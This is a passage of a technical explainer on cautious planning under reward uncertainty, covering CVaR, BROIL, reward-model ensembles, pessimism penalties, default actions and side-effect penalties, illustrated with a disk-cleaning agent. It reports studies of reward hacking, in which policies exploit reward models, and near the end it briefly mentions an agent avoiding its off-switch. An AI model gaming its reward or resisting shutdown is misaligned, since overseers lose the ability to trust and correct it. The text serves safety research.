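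The weakness of CVaR is that someone has to choose the share, which can greatly affect what the agent does. In the disk example, the agent does nothing if the share is below about 9.5%, archives if it is between that and 92%, and deletes if it is higher. The agent's choice also depends on the probabilities. With the share at 10%, raising the chance that the owner needs the folders from 8% to 8.5% switches the agent from archiving to doing nothing. An agent that averages is about as sensitive, but errors in the probabilities switch it between archiving and deleting, which is much worse.

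### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

A designer can also blend the average with CVaR. Brown and colleagues do this in Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL, which looks for the policy that maximises

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

The reward function R is distributed according to the agent's posterior, and ψ(π, R) measures how well the policy does under R. With λ = 1 the agent maximises its average score, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the disk example with the 10% tail, deleting scores 6.2λ − 28(1 − λ) and archiving scores 5.96λ − 3.4(1 − λ). Deleting scores higher only if 0.24λ > 24.6(1 − λ), which requires putting more than 99% of the weight on the average. With the 5% tail, the agent does nothing when λ is below about 0.17, and archives from there until λ exceeds 0.99. The blend therefore archives over a much wider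 range of settings than CVaR at 5% alone would suggest.

In a problem with many steps, there are far too many policies to compare one by one. Brown and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancies, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's total reward under any one hypothesis is then a weighted sum of its occupancies. The program has three kinds of variables:

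- an occupancy u for every pair of state and action, with constraints that make the visits to each state add up correctly;
- the threshold σ from the CVaR formula;
- a shortfall zᵢ for each hypothesis, which must be at least zero and at least σ minus the policy's score under that hypothesis.

The objective is λ times the average score plus (1 − λ) times [σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]. This objective is linear, so an ordinary solver finds the best policy. The agent recovers the policy by dividing each action's occupancy in a state by the total occupancy of that state. For a grid with 3,600 states, the solver took about two minutes on a laptop. The method assumes that the agent has a finite set of states and knows how its actions change the world.

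Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that wears out over four stages. At each stage the owner can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very costly, especially when the machine is old. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set CVaR to the worst 1% of cases. The policy with the best average never replaced anything. With λ = 0, the policy always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes at the two before it. The policies in between gave up a little average return for much better results in the worst cases.

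In the other experiment, an agent saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to white cells on the way to the exit, but the demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions that fitted the demonstration, and Brown and colleagues compared two versions of ψ. The absolute version uses the policy's expected return. The relative version subtracts the demonstrator's expected return under the same reward function, so a policy scores well if it does better than the demonstrator.

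With λ = 0, the absolute policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also be penalized and a long detour crosses many of them. The relative policy avoided red cells because its objective compares the agent with the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells. If white cells are penalized, both lose reward and the difference stays small, but if red cells are penalized, only the agent loses reward. As λ rose, the relative policy also took the shortcut.

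BROIL did better than two older methods on both average return and the worst 5% of cases. One older method planned against an adversarial reward, and the other did not account for risk. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised, which favours BROIL. The grid was a small example built to show the differences clearly.

### Training cautious policies by trial and error

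Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to robots that move continuously and don't know in advance what their actions will do. Their algorithm runs the current policy, scores the recorded behaviour under every reward hypothesis, and finds the threshold σ by trying each of these scores. It then adjusts the policy to improve its performance, giving hypothesis i a weight of

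pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the policy's score under hypothesis i is at or below σ, and λ otherwise)

Each round of training therefore concentrates on the hypotheses under which the policy currently does worst. When λ = 1, the extra weight disappears and the algorithm trains on the mean reward. Scoring the same behaviour under many hypotheses takes more computation but no additional trials.

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past grey regions that it could cross or avoid. A crossing was worth 40 or 50 points with a total probability of 70%, 0 with 20%, −40 with 5% and −500 with 5%, for an average of +5. The robot drove straight through the regions when λ was high and went almost entirely around them when λ was low. But training became unstable close to λ = 0, and the policy at λ = 0, which should have been the most cautious, had a worse average return and a worse CVaR than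 the one at λ = 0.2. A designer therefore needs to check how the trained policy performs in its worst cases.

In the TrashBot test, a robot had to learn from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations to collect trash and stay out of a grey border. With the blended rule, it collected 8.4 pieces of trash on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A robot that used the mean of the same posterior collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps in the border. The mean reward gave about as much credit for being in the white area as for collecting trash, so the robot could score well without collecting much. The blended rule also accounted for hypotheses that gave the white area a negative weight, so the robot had to collect trash to do well under all the hypotheses. However, Javed and colleagues reported only the best value of λ for this test, and choosing it that way requires knowing the result.

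*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper with the uncertain tile, also ran a larger test of CVaR on 100 random grids. After showing an agent five short demonstrations on each grid, it compared a policy optimized for the posterior mean with one optimized for the worst 10% of the posterior. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. Averages over the posterior can exceed 100 because some of its reward functions give higher rewards than the true one.

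| Posterior and policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate posterior, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate posterior, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Approximate posterior, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Approximate posterior, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

The accurate posterior came from a slow sampling method, and the approximate one from the faster method that *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces. With the accurate posterior, CVaR lowered the average score by 4.4 points, raised the score in the worst cases by 2.2, and hardly changed the score on the true reward. With the approximate posterior, it lowered the average score by 16.8 points and raised the score in the worst cases by only 0.7. The standard errors are between about 2 and 4 points, so neither gain is clear. An approximation is most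 likely to get the tail of a posterior wrong, and CVaR depends entirely on the tail. The best policy for the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst 10% of the accurate posterior, because it was not optimized to avoid states that the demonstrations had left uncertain.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertain rewards in a problem where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees what it earns. It measures regret against the option with the best CVaR under the agent's current posterior, which may not be the best option under the true reward. Low regret therefore shows that the agent applies its caution consistently, but not that the caution is worthwhile.

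### Taking the minimum at each step or over the whole plan

When a plan has several steps, worst-case planning can mean two things. The agent can find the single worst hypothesis for the whole plan, or find the worst hypothesis for each step and add up the results. Under the second method, the worst case can include people's goals changing from one step to the next.

Suppose that on another night there are two old folders, and the agent knows the owner needs exactly one of them in the morning but not which. Archiving the needed folder scores −6, archiving the other scores 7, and leaving both alone scores 0. Archiving both scores 1 whichever one the owner needs, so an agent that takes the minimum over the whole plan archives both. If it takes a separate minimum at each step, archiving both scores −6 − 6 = −12, so it leaves them alone. That score assumes the owner needs both folders, which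 the agent has already ruled out.

*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) proves this in general. Step-by-step worst-case planning gives the right answer for the smallest set of rewards that contains the agent's list and lets the reward in each state vary independently. With many states, this set can be much larger than the original list, so the plan can be far too conservative. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) measures a similar loss when the agent is uncertain about the effects of its actions. The researchers scored each plan assuming their original model was correct, with 100 as the score of a plan that ignored uncertainty. At three increasing levels of uncertainty, plans that treated the states as independent scored 91.5, 91.4 and 89.6, while plans that kept the links between states scored 100, 92.9 and 92.9.

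Researchers accept this drawback because the general problem is hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that it is strongly NP-hard, and that assuming independent states lets an agent plan one state at a time, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. But an agent that is uncertain only about the reward often doesn't need this assumption. Linear programs like the one in BROIL handle the whole plan at once, and Regan and Boutilier don't treat steps as independent for minimax regret because that would give the adversary too much power.

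Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless chose the step-by-step minimum for their lava robot. In a preliminary comparison, it was substantially more robust than the minimum over the whole route, and this choice made a bigger difference than any other they tested. They suspect this was because their approximate posterior was only a sample of reward functions. The step-by-step rule needs one sampled reward that penalises lava, another that penalises some other terrain, and so on. The whole-route rule needs a single sampled reward that gets the worst case right for every kind of terrain, which a small sample may not include. Their main experiment also counted only contact with lava, which favoured more conservative rules.

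### Choosing the reference point

Worst-case planning compares scores across hypotheses, so it depends on where zero falls on each hypothesis's scale. Adding the same number to every score in one row of the disk table doesn't change how the actions rank in that row or what a person with those wishes would choose. It also shifts the averages of all three actions by the same amount, so an agent that averages would still make the same choice. But it can change which action has the best worst case.

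Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. If the designer shifts the features by −φ₂, the second action scores zero under every set of weights w, and the first scores w·(φ₁ − φ₂). If the first action is worse than the second under some w in the posterior, its worst score is negative, and the agent picks the second. Shifting by −φ₁ instead makes the first action win in the same way. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so an arbitrary choice can decide what the agent does.

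In the disk example, the agent can choose any one action as the reference and, in each row, subtract that action's score from every score. The table shows each action's worst-case score after the subtraction.

| Action used as the reference point | Delete | Archive | Do nothing | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | −3 | −14 | Delete |
| Archive | −67 | 0 | −11 | Archive |
| Do nothing | −56 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

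The agent chooses the reference action each time. An agent following a rule meant to prevent disasters will delete the folders if the designer happens to measure every action against deleting, and so will an agent using CVaR at 10%. The relative version of BROIL uses the same subtraction, with the demonstrator's behaviour as the reference, which is why it kept to white cells as the demonstrator had.

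Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best action in the same row, so a constant added to the row cancels out. But it still depends on the scale. If the agent multiplies every score in the "morning" row by ten, the ranking in that row stays the same, but the regret of archiving there rises from 2 to 20, and the agent chooses to do nothing. The averaging agent also changes its choice and now archives. Brown and colleagues give the weights of every sampled reward function the same overall size. This makes the hypotheses comparable by convention, though a person might care much more about the outcome under one hypothesis than under another.

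Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for the lava robot:

- **The initial state.** Its features count as zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the hypotheses disagree strongly.
- **The training feature counts.** The robot measures each route against the features it would have collected in training, so it defaults to behaving as it did there.
- **The other available routes.** For each hypothesis, the robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ) over all routes. This adjusts for how much reward is available under that hypothesis.

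Subtracting the logarithm comes close to minimax regret, because the logarithm of such a sum is a smoothed version of the highest score. In the disk example, the worst-case scores are about −67 for deleting, −3.05 for archiving and −14.05 for doing nothing, so the agent archives. These scores are almost exactly the negatives of the largest regrets.

The training feature counts did best in the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. The disk agent has never dealt with old folders, so it has no familiar plan to follow.

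## Keep the plan within what a learned reward model has seen

Cautious planning rules need several reward hypotheses to compare. An agent that gets its reward from a neural network, called a reward model, often has only one, because the network returns a single number for each action or output. The agent can't tell from that number whether the input resembled the training data.

### Why an unfamiliar action gets a confident score

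Designers usually train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Outputs unlike any in the pairs don't affect the fit, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates. If the disk's owner had only judged outputs that cleared temporary files, the network might learn that freeing more space is better and score deleting the old folders highest.

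Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this extrapolation varies. At each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each into a reward model five times, with different seeds. At the largest size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on new pairs of summaries, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 generated summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

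The scores also become less accurate outside what the reward model's training data supports. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model against a reward model and compared the reward model's preferences with those of a larger model that stood in for human judgement. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the responses contained only tokens (words or pieces of words) that the reward model's training data supported, and on 58.10% for other responses. Guessing would give 50%.

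### Why optimisation finds the overrated options

Overestimates do more harm than underestimates, as Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove. Let f(x) be the true score of option x and f̂(x) its estimated score. Let x* be the option that is really best and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of ([f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]) + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

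The left side is the loss from trusting the estimates. The first term on the right is small if at least one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low. The last term is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high, so a single bad overestimate can cause a large loss.

Searching through more options makes this worse. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 such plans, it will be about 3.9 on average.

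The same thing happens when a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy on maths problems rose at first and then fell as N grew to 512. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

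### Penalise disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data. Where the data settle the matter, the models tend to agree, and elsewhere they may extrapolate in different ways. The agent can treat each model as one reward hypothesis. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

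- the mean, μ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k;
- the lowest score, min(R₁, …, R_k), which is worst-case planning over the ensemble;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ², where σ² is the average squared difference between a score and the mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the disk agent has three reward models trained on the owner's reactions to earlier clean-ups. They give the three actions these hypothetical scores, and λ is 0.5.

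| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 9 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 24.7 | −6.3 |
| Archive | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Do nothing | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

An agent that ranks the actions by their mean deletes the folders. With either of the other rules, it archives them, because the models disagree much more about deleting. But if the penalty strength λ is below 0.05, the agent still deletes them, and if λ is above about 1.9, the agent does nothing.

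Like any worst-case rule, choosing by the lowest score also depends on where each model's zero is, and the Bradley–Terry formula leaves that zero arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score from model 3 raises the lowest score to 9 for deleting and 6 for archiving, so the agent deletes the folders. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

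With λ at 0.5, the penalised score for deleting is −6.3, although no model scores it below −1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why this happens. They derive all three rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

r̃ = −t log[(exp(−R₁/t) + … + exp(−R_k/t)) / k]

As with CVaR, r̃ is the mean score after an adversary shifts the probabilities, but the adversary now faces a penalty, set by t, for shifting them. A larger t limits the shift more, so r̃ moves from the lowest score toward the mean as t increases from near zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2t), so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 corresponds to t = 1. But three scores with one far below the others don't form a bell curve. The full formula with t = 1 gives 0.1 for deleting and 3.1 for archiving, so the agent still archives, and neither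 value is below the lowest score a model gave that action.

The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five, and the same calculation gives 100% for three. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the full formula depends on features of the distribution that are even harder to estimate. They test none of the rules in experiments.

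*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses another form of discount, a reciprocal that shrinks a score smoothly as uncertainty grows. It counts disagreement among simulated human annotators, as well as among models, as uncertainty. Scores divided this way have to be positive, because dividing −4 by 2 gives −2, which makes an uncertain bad action look better.

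### Penalise distance from the data

Another way to stay near the data is to penalise the agent for behaving differently from some reference policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model against a reward model, the reference is the policy before training:

adjusted reward = R(a) − c × log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the original policy takes action a, π(a) is the new probability, and c is the strength of the penalty. The average penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ. If the original policy deleted old folders 1% of the time and the new one would delete them 90% of the time, the penalty for deleting is c × log 90, or about 4.5c. The penalty is the same whether the reward model was trained on thousands of such deletions or none.

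Buckman and colleagues compare this kind of penalty with one that tracks uncertainty. Their agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't gather more, much like an agent working while nobody can answer. In simplified form, the two estimates of a plan's value V in a given state are

V = r + γV′ − αu (uncertainty penalty)

V = r + γV′ − αD / (1 − γ)² (distance penalty)

where r is the estimated immediate reward, V′ is the estimated value of the next state, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards. The bound u says how wrong the estimates could be given the records. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the plan's action probabilities are from those in the records. The strength α runs from 0 to 1.

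Suppose the records cover 1,000 nights with old folders, and the agent archived the folders on 900 nights and deleted them on 100. For a plan that always deletes, D is 0.9. With 10,000 nights in the same proportions, the agent would have seen 1,000 deletions, and a typical bound u would be about three times smaller. But D would still be 0.9, so the distance penalty would still discourage deleting even if all 1,000 deletions had gone well.

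Buckman and colleagues prove that the distance penalty is an uncertainty penalty with the loosest possible bound, so a tighter bound can always replace it. In their tests on a small grid with up to 200,000 recorded steps, the uncertainty method approached the best policy as the records grew. The distance method did not, though it did somewhat better than copying the recorded behaviour. With no penalty, the guarantee requires the records to reveal the value of every possible plan, whereas with α = 1 they need to cover only one good plan.

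The difficulty is calculating u. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no useful bound for neural networks, and concluded that distance penalties would remain the only theoretically motivated choice until someone found one. Disagreement in an ensemble is a practical substitute for u, but the error can be larger than the disagreement.

### What ensembles achieved in experiments

The 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues gave early, encouraging results. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs in place of a human. The researchers used these labels to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters. The members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement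 among human annotators. They then either picked the best of up to 12,500 answers or trained a language model with reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

When picking answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the plain mean did when labels were wrong. The ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (c = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, which noticeably reduced performance.

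Later the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion about ensembles. They used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, and compared ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On the summarisation task, when the largest models picked among generated answers, the chosen answers beat the original policy's 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single model. Coste and colleagues had used shared pretraining, which takes less compute. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious rules, and that using the lowest score worked worse overall.

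Still, none of the ensembles stopped reinforcement learning from exploiting features that every member had wrongly learned to reward. After training, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy.

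Disagreement can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose model i gives an action its true score plus b + eᵢ, where b is the shared error and eᵢ is the model's own. The mean contains b, but the variance depends only on the eᵢ because b cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point geometrically and adds that search can exploit the shared error. In the disk example, if all three models had learned that freeing space is always good, they might score deletion 10, 10 and 9. Deletion would then have the highest mean, the highest minimum score and almost no variance, so all three rules would choose it.

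More varied training helps only up to a point. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, trains each reward model on a different part of the data stream and penalizes disagreement by subtracting 0.01 times the standard deviation of their scores. It acknowledges that this doesn't remove biases the models share, and that its experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

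### Rule out actions the data do not support

Dai and colleagues try to mark out the region where the reward model's scores mean something. They train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score responses. An action is then supported if this prediction gives it a probability above zero. During reinforcement learning, the value of a supported action follows the ordinary formula, and any other action gets the lowest possible value:

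Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) if the data support a in state s, and r_min / (1 − γ) otherwise

where s′ is the next state and r_min is the lowest reward the model can give. They prove that this method converges to the best policy that uses only supported actions. A KL penalty would also change the rewards of familiar actions.

The tests used reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters again stood in for human judgement. The new method avoided overoptimisation at all three sizes and reached the highest true scores. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including ensembles of four reward models. The KL penalty failed even when the policy had moved less from its starting point.

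The boundary is only as accurate as the prediction used to draw it, and the approach assumes that the reward model is accurate inside it. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response at all. If the disk agent's training never included old folders, deleting them, archiving them and leaving them alone may all get the lowest possible value, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any of these options.

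### Use the penalty in training or at deployment

A designer can add a penalty during training so that the agent learns to avoid actions whose rewards are uncertain. This adds no computation when the agent runs. But the trained agent has no separate measure of how uncertain a new action's reward is, and further training may undo its caution.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in early training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a language model at three levels of caution, then let each version learn from three small reward models. Their measure of damage rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This evidence is weak because the measure counts only moments when the proxy had improved more than true performance, and most of the time it had not. At one point the difference between the two improvements reached about −3 million,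 probably because the calculation divides by a starting score close to zero.

At deployment, the agent can instead calculate a cautious score for each proposed action before acting. It can use the scores to rank the proposals, as in the disk example, or to veto some of them. Suppose it vetoes any action that scores below doing nothing. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, deleting scores −6.3 and doing nothing scores −4, so the agent vetoes deleting. Under the lowest-score rule, deleting scores −1 and is allowed, though archiving still ranks higher. If the archive were full and deleting were the only alternative to doing nothing, an agent using the variance rule would leave the folders alone, while one using the lowest-score rule would delete them.

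Neither use at deployment improves the proposals, and the agent has to run extra models every time it acts. Yu and colleagues reduce this extra computation by using one extra network instead of an ensemble. They train it on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its prediction error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the extra network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

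| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | Other reasoning tasks, best N | Other reasoning tasks, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On the maths problems, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other tasks, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. Subtracting a penalty from a bad score leaves much of it in place, so a designer who can't trust the reward model in a new domain may do better to drop it there.

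Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply caution at both stages. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers split the pairs into separate subsets, train one model on each, and combine the models to generate answers. An answer's combined probability is proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, after a correction that puts the models on a common zero point. An answer is therefore likely only if every model gives it a high probability.

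For a finite list of prompts and answers, the data provably need to cover only the answers of one good policy, as in the analysis by Buckman and colleagues. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks in general. In experiments, a faster approximation beat the initial model 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with at most 70.7% and 82.8% for two earlier cautious methods. Adding more models to the ensemble eventually worsened results for two of the base models, because each member then learned from less data.

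The exact version of their method draws an answer from one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, repeating until it accepts one. This takes longer when the models disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a model could reply that it doesn't know after too many failed attempts. An agent with no human to ask could switch to its fallback at the same point.

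### Unfamiliar benefits

The same penalties rule out good actions that are new to the agent. Suppose the disk agent finds a new compression tool that would free enough space and leave every folder readable. The owner would give it a 9. The tool wasn't in the three reward models' training data, and they score it 14, 9 and 1. Its mean of 8 is the highest of any option, but its lowest score is 1 and its penalised score is −6.3. Both cautious rules therefore choose archiving, which has a lowest score of 2 and a penalised score of 2.7. The disagreement shows that the models' scores for the tool are uncertain, and it would be much the same if the tool corrupted files.

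Buckman and colleagues saw this drawback in Freeway, one of four simple video games in their tests. When the recorded behaviour was partly random, an agent with no penalty played almost perfectly, while the cautious agent did barely better than copying the records. A distance constraint can be even stricter, because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier best-of-N methods for this, because some of the unusual answers those methods reject are better than the typical ones.

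## Choose what the agent does by default

A cautious rule can veto every action an agent proposes. The agent still does something then, even if it only sits idle, and the designer has to choose this default. Researchers who study side effects also use defaults to measure an action's impact, which is how far the action moves the world from where the default would have left it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that they use this comparison to measure impact, not to judge performance. A default can therefore be a useful baseline even if it is a bad thing to do.

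### Five candidate defaults

**Doing nothing** works only if events turn out acceptably without the agent. In the disk example, the job fails and the score is −4. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a worse case, in which an agent driving a car on a winding road crashes if it does nothing.

**Staying in the current state** differs from doing nothing whenever other people or processes are changing the world. To keep the disk as it was at bedtime, the agent would have to stop every program that writes to it, including the 06:00 job. This default assumes that people want things to stay as they are. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and an agent that tries to preserve the current state takes the dish away.

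**Taking a reversible step**, such as archiving the folders, works only if somebody can undo it before it does harm. It fails if the owner needs the folders first thing in the morning.

**Repeating behaviour that people accepted before** assumes that the new situation resembles the old ones, and that people stayed silent because they approved. The approach suited the lava robot, whose test maps were much like its training maps. But suppose the owner has let the agent delete month-old logs every week. If somebody broke into the computer five weeks ago, the next deletion destroys the evidence.

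**Running a prepared safe routine** means following a procedure that designers wrote and tested in advance, such as a driverless car's manoeuvre for pulling over. Its safety depends on whether the designers foresaw the situation and whether the agent can recognise it. Otherwise the routine can cause harm, as it did in San Francisco in 2023, when a driverless car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

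### How to measure reversibility

A designer who prefers reversible steps needs a way to tell which steps are reversible. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The discount γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting to y. With a smaller γ, a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable.

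An agent can also estimate reversibility from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes an agent that notes each state and action, checks whether it comes back to that state within K steps, and keeps a running average of the results. With enough visits, the average approaches the probability of returning within K steps. The estimate therefore depends on K. If each step takes an hour and the archive needs five hours to return the folders, archiving looks irreversible with K = 3 and may look fully reversible with K = 8. The average also counts only the returns the agent actually made, so an agent that never fetches anything back from the archive would conclude that archiving is permanent, even if it could have retrieved the folders.

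*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a model to predict reversibility from labelled examples. It needs fewer labels because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can label a whole recorded run by finding its first irreversible state. They could find that state in a run of 1,000 steps with about ten checks, by repeatedly halving the run. They have to do this work before the agent is left alone.

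### Relative reachability

The simplest penalty for side effects is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the state the agent compares it with. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. The disk agent can't restore the temporary files it has cleared, so deleting the only copy of somebody's results after that would add nothing to the penalty.

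Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many states have become harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The agent then maximises its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the disk has only three states, moving or deleting the folders takes one step, and restoring them from the archive takes five. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

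| Current state | Folders in place | Folders archived | Folders deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place (agent did nothing) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Archived | 0.59 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with doing nothing, archiving reduces only the reachability of the first state, so its penalty is (0.41 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.14. The penalty for deleting is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63. If the agent takes its instruction to free space at face value, the task rewards come from the "clutter" row: 10 for deleting, 7 for archiving and −4 for doing nothing. The agent then archives the folders if β is between about 6 and 81. With γ = 1, archiving has no penalty, because the agent can eventually get the folders back.

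This calculation doesn't use the hypotheses or their probabilities. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from deleting the folders even when the reason to keep them is one that nobody listed. But the penalty is also the same whether the folders are almost certainly clutter or probably the only copy of something.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals the agent isn't pursuing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

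R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the task reward, ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s. The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

For the disk, take two auxiliary goals with these hypothetical values.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
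|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old folders | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Store new files | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Change divided by 12 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Deleting scores 10 − 1.33λ, archiving scores 7 − 0.83λ, and doing nothing still scores −4. The agent deletes the folders if λ is below 6, archives them if λ is between 6 and 13.2, and does nothing if λ is higher.

More than half of the penalty for archiving comes from the six extra points for storing new files, which the owner asked for. If the formula counted only decreases, as relative reachability does, the agent would keep archiving until λ reached 33. Turner and colleagues also count increases because, if doing nothing would lead to somebody switching the agent off, avoiding the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that.

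### The five gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids:

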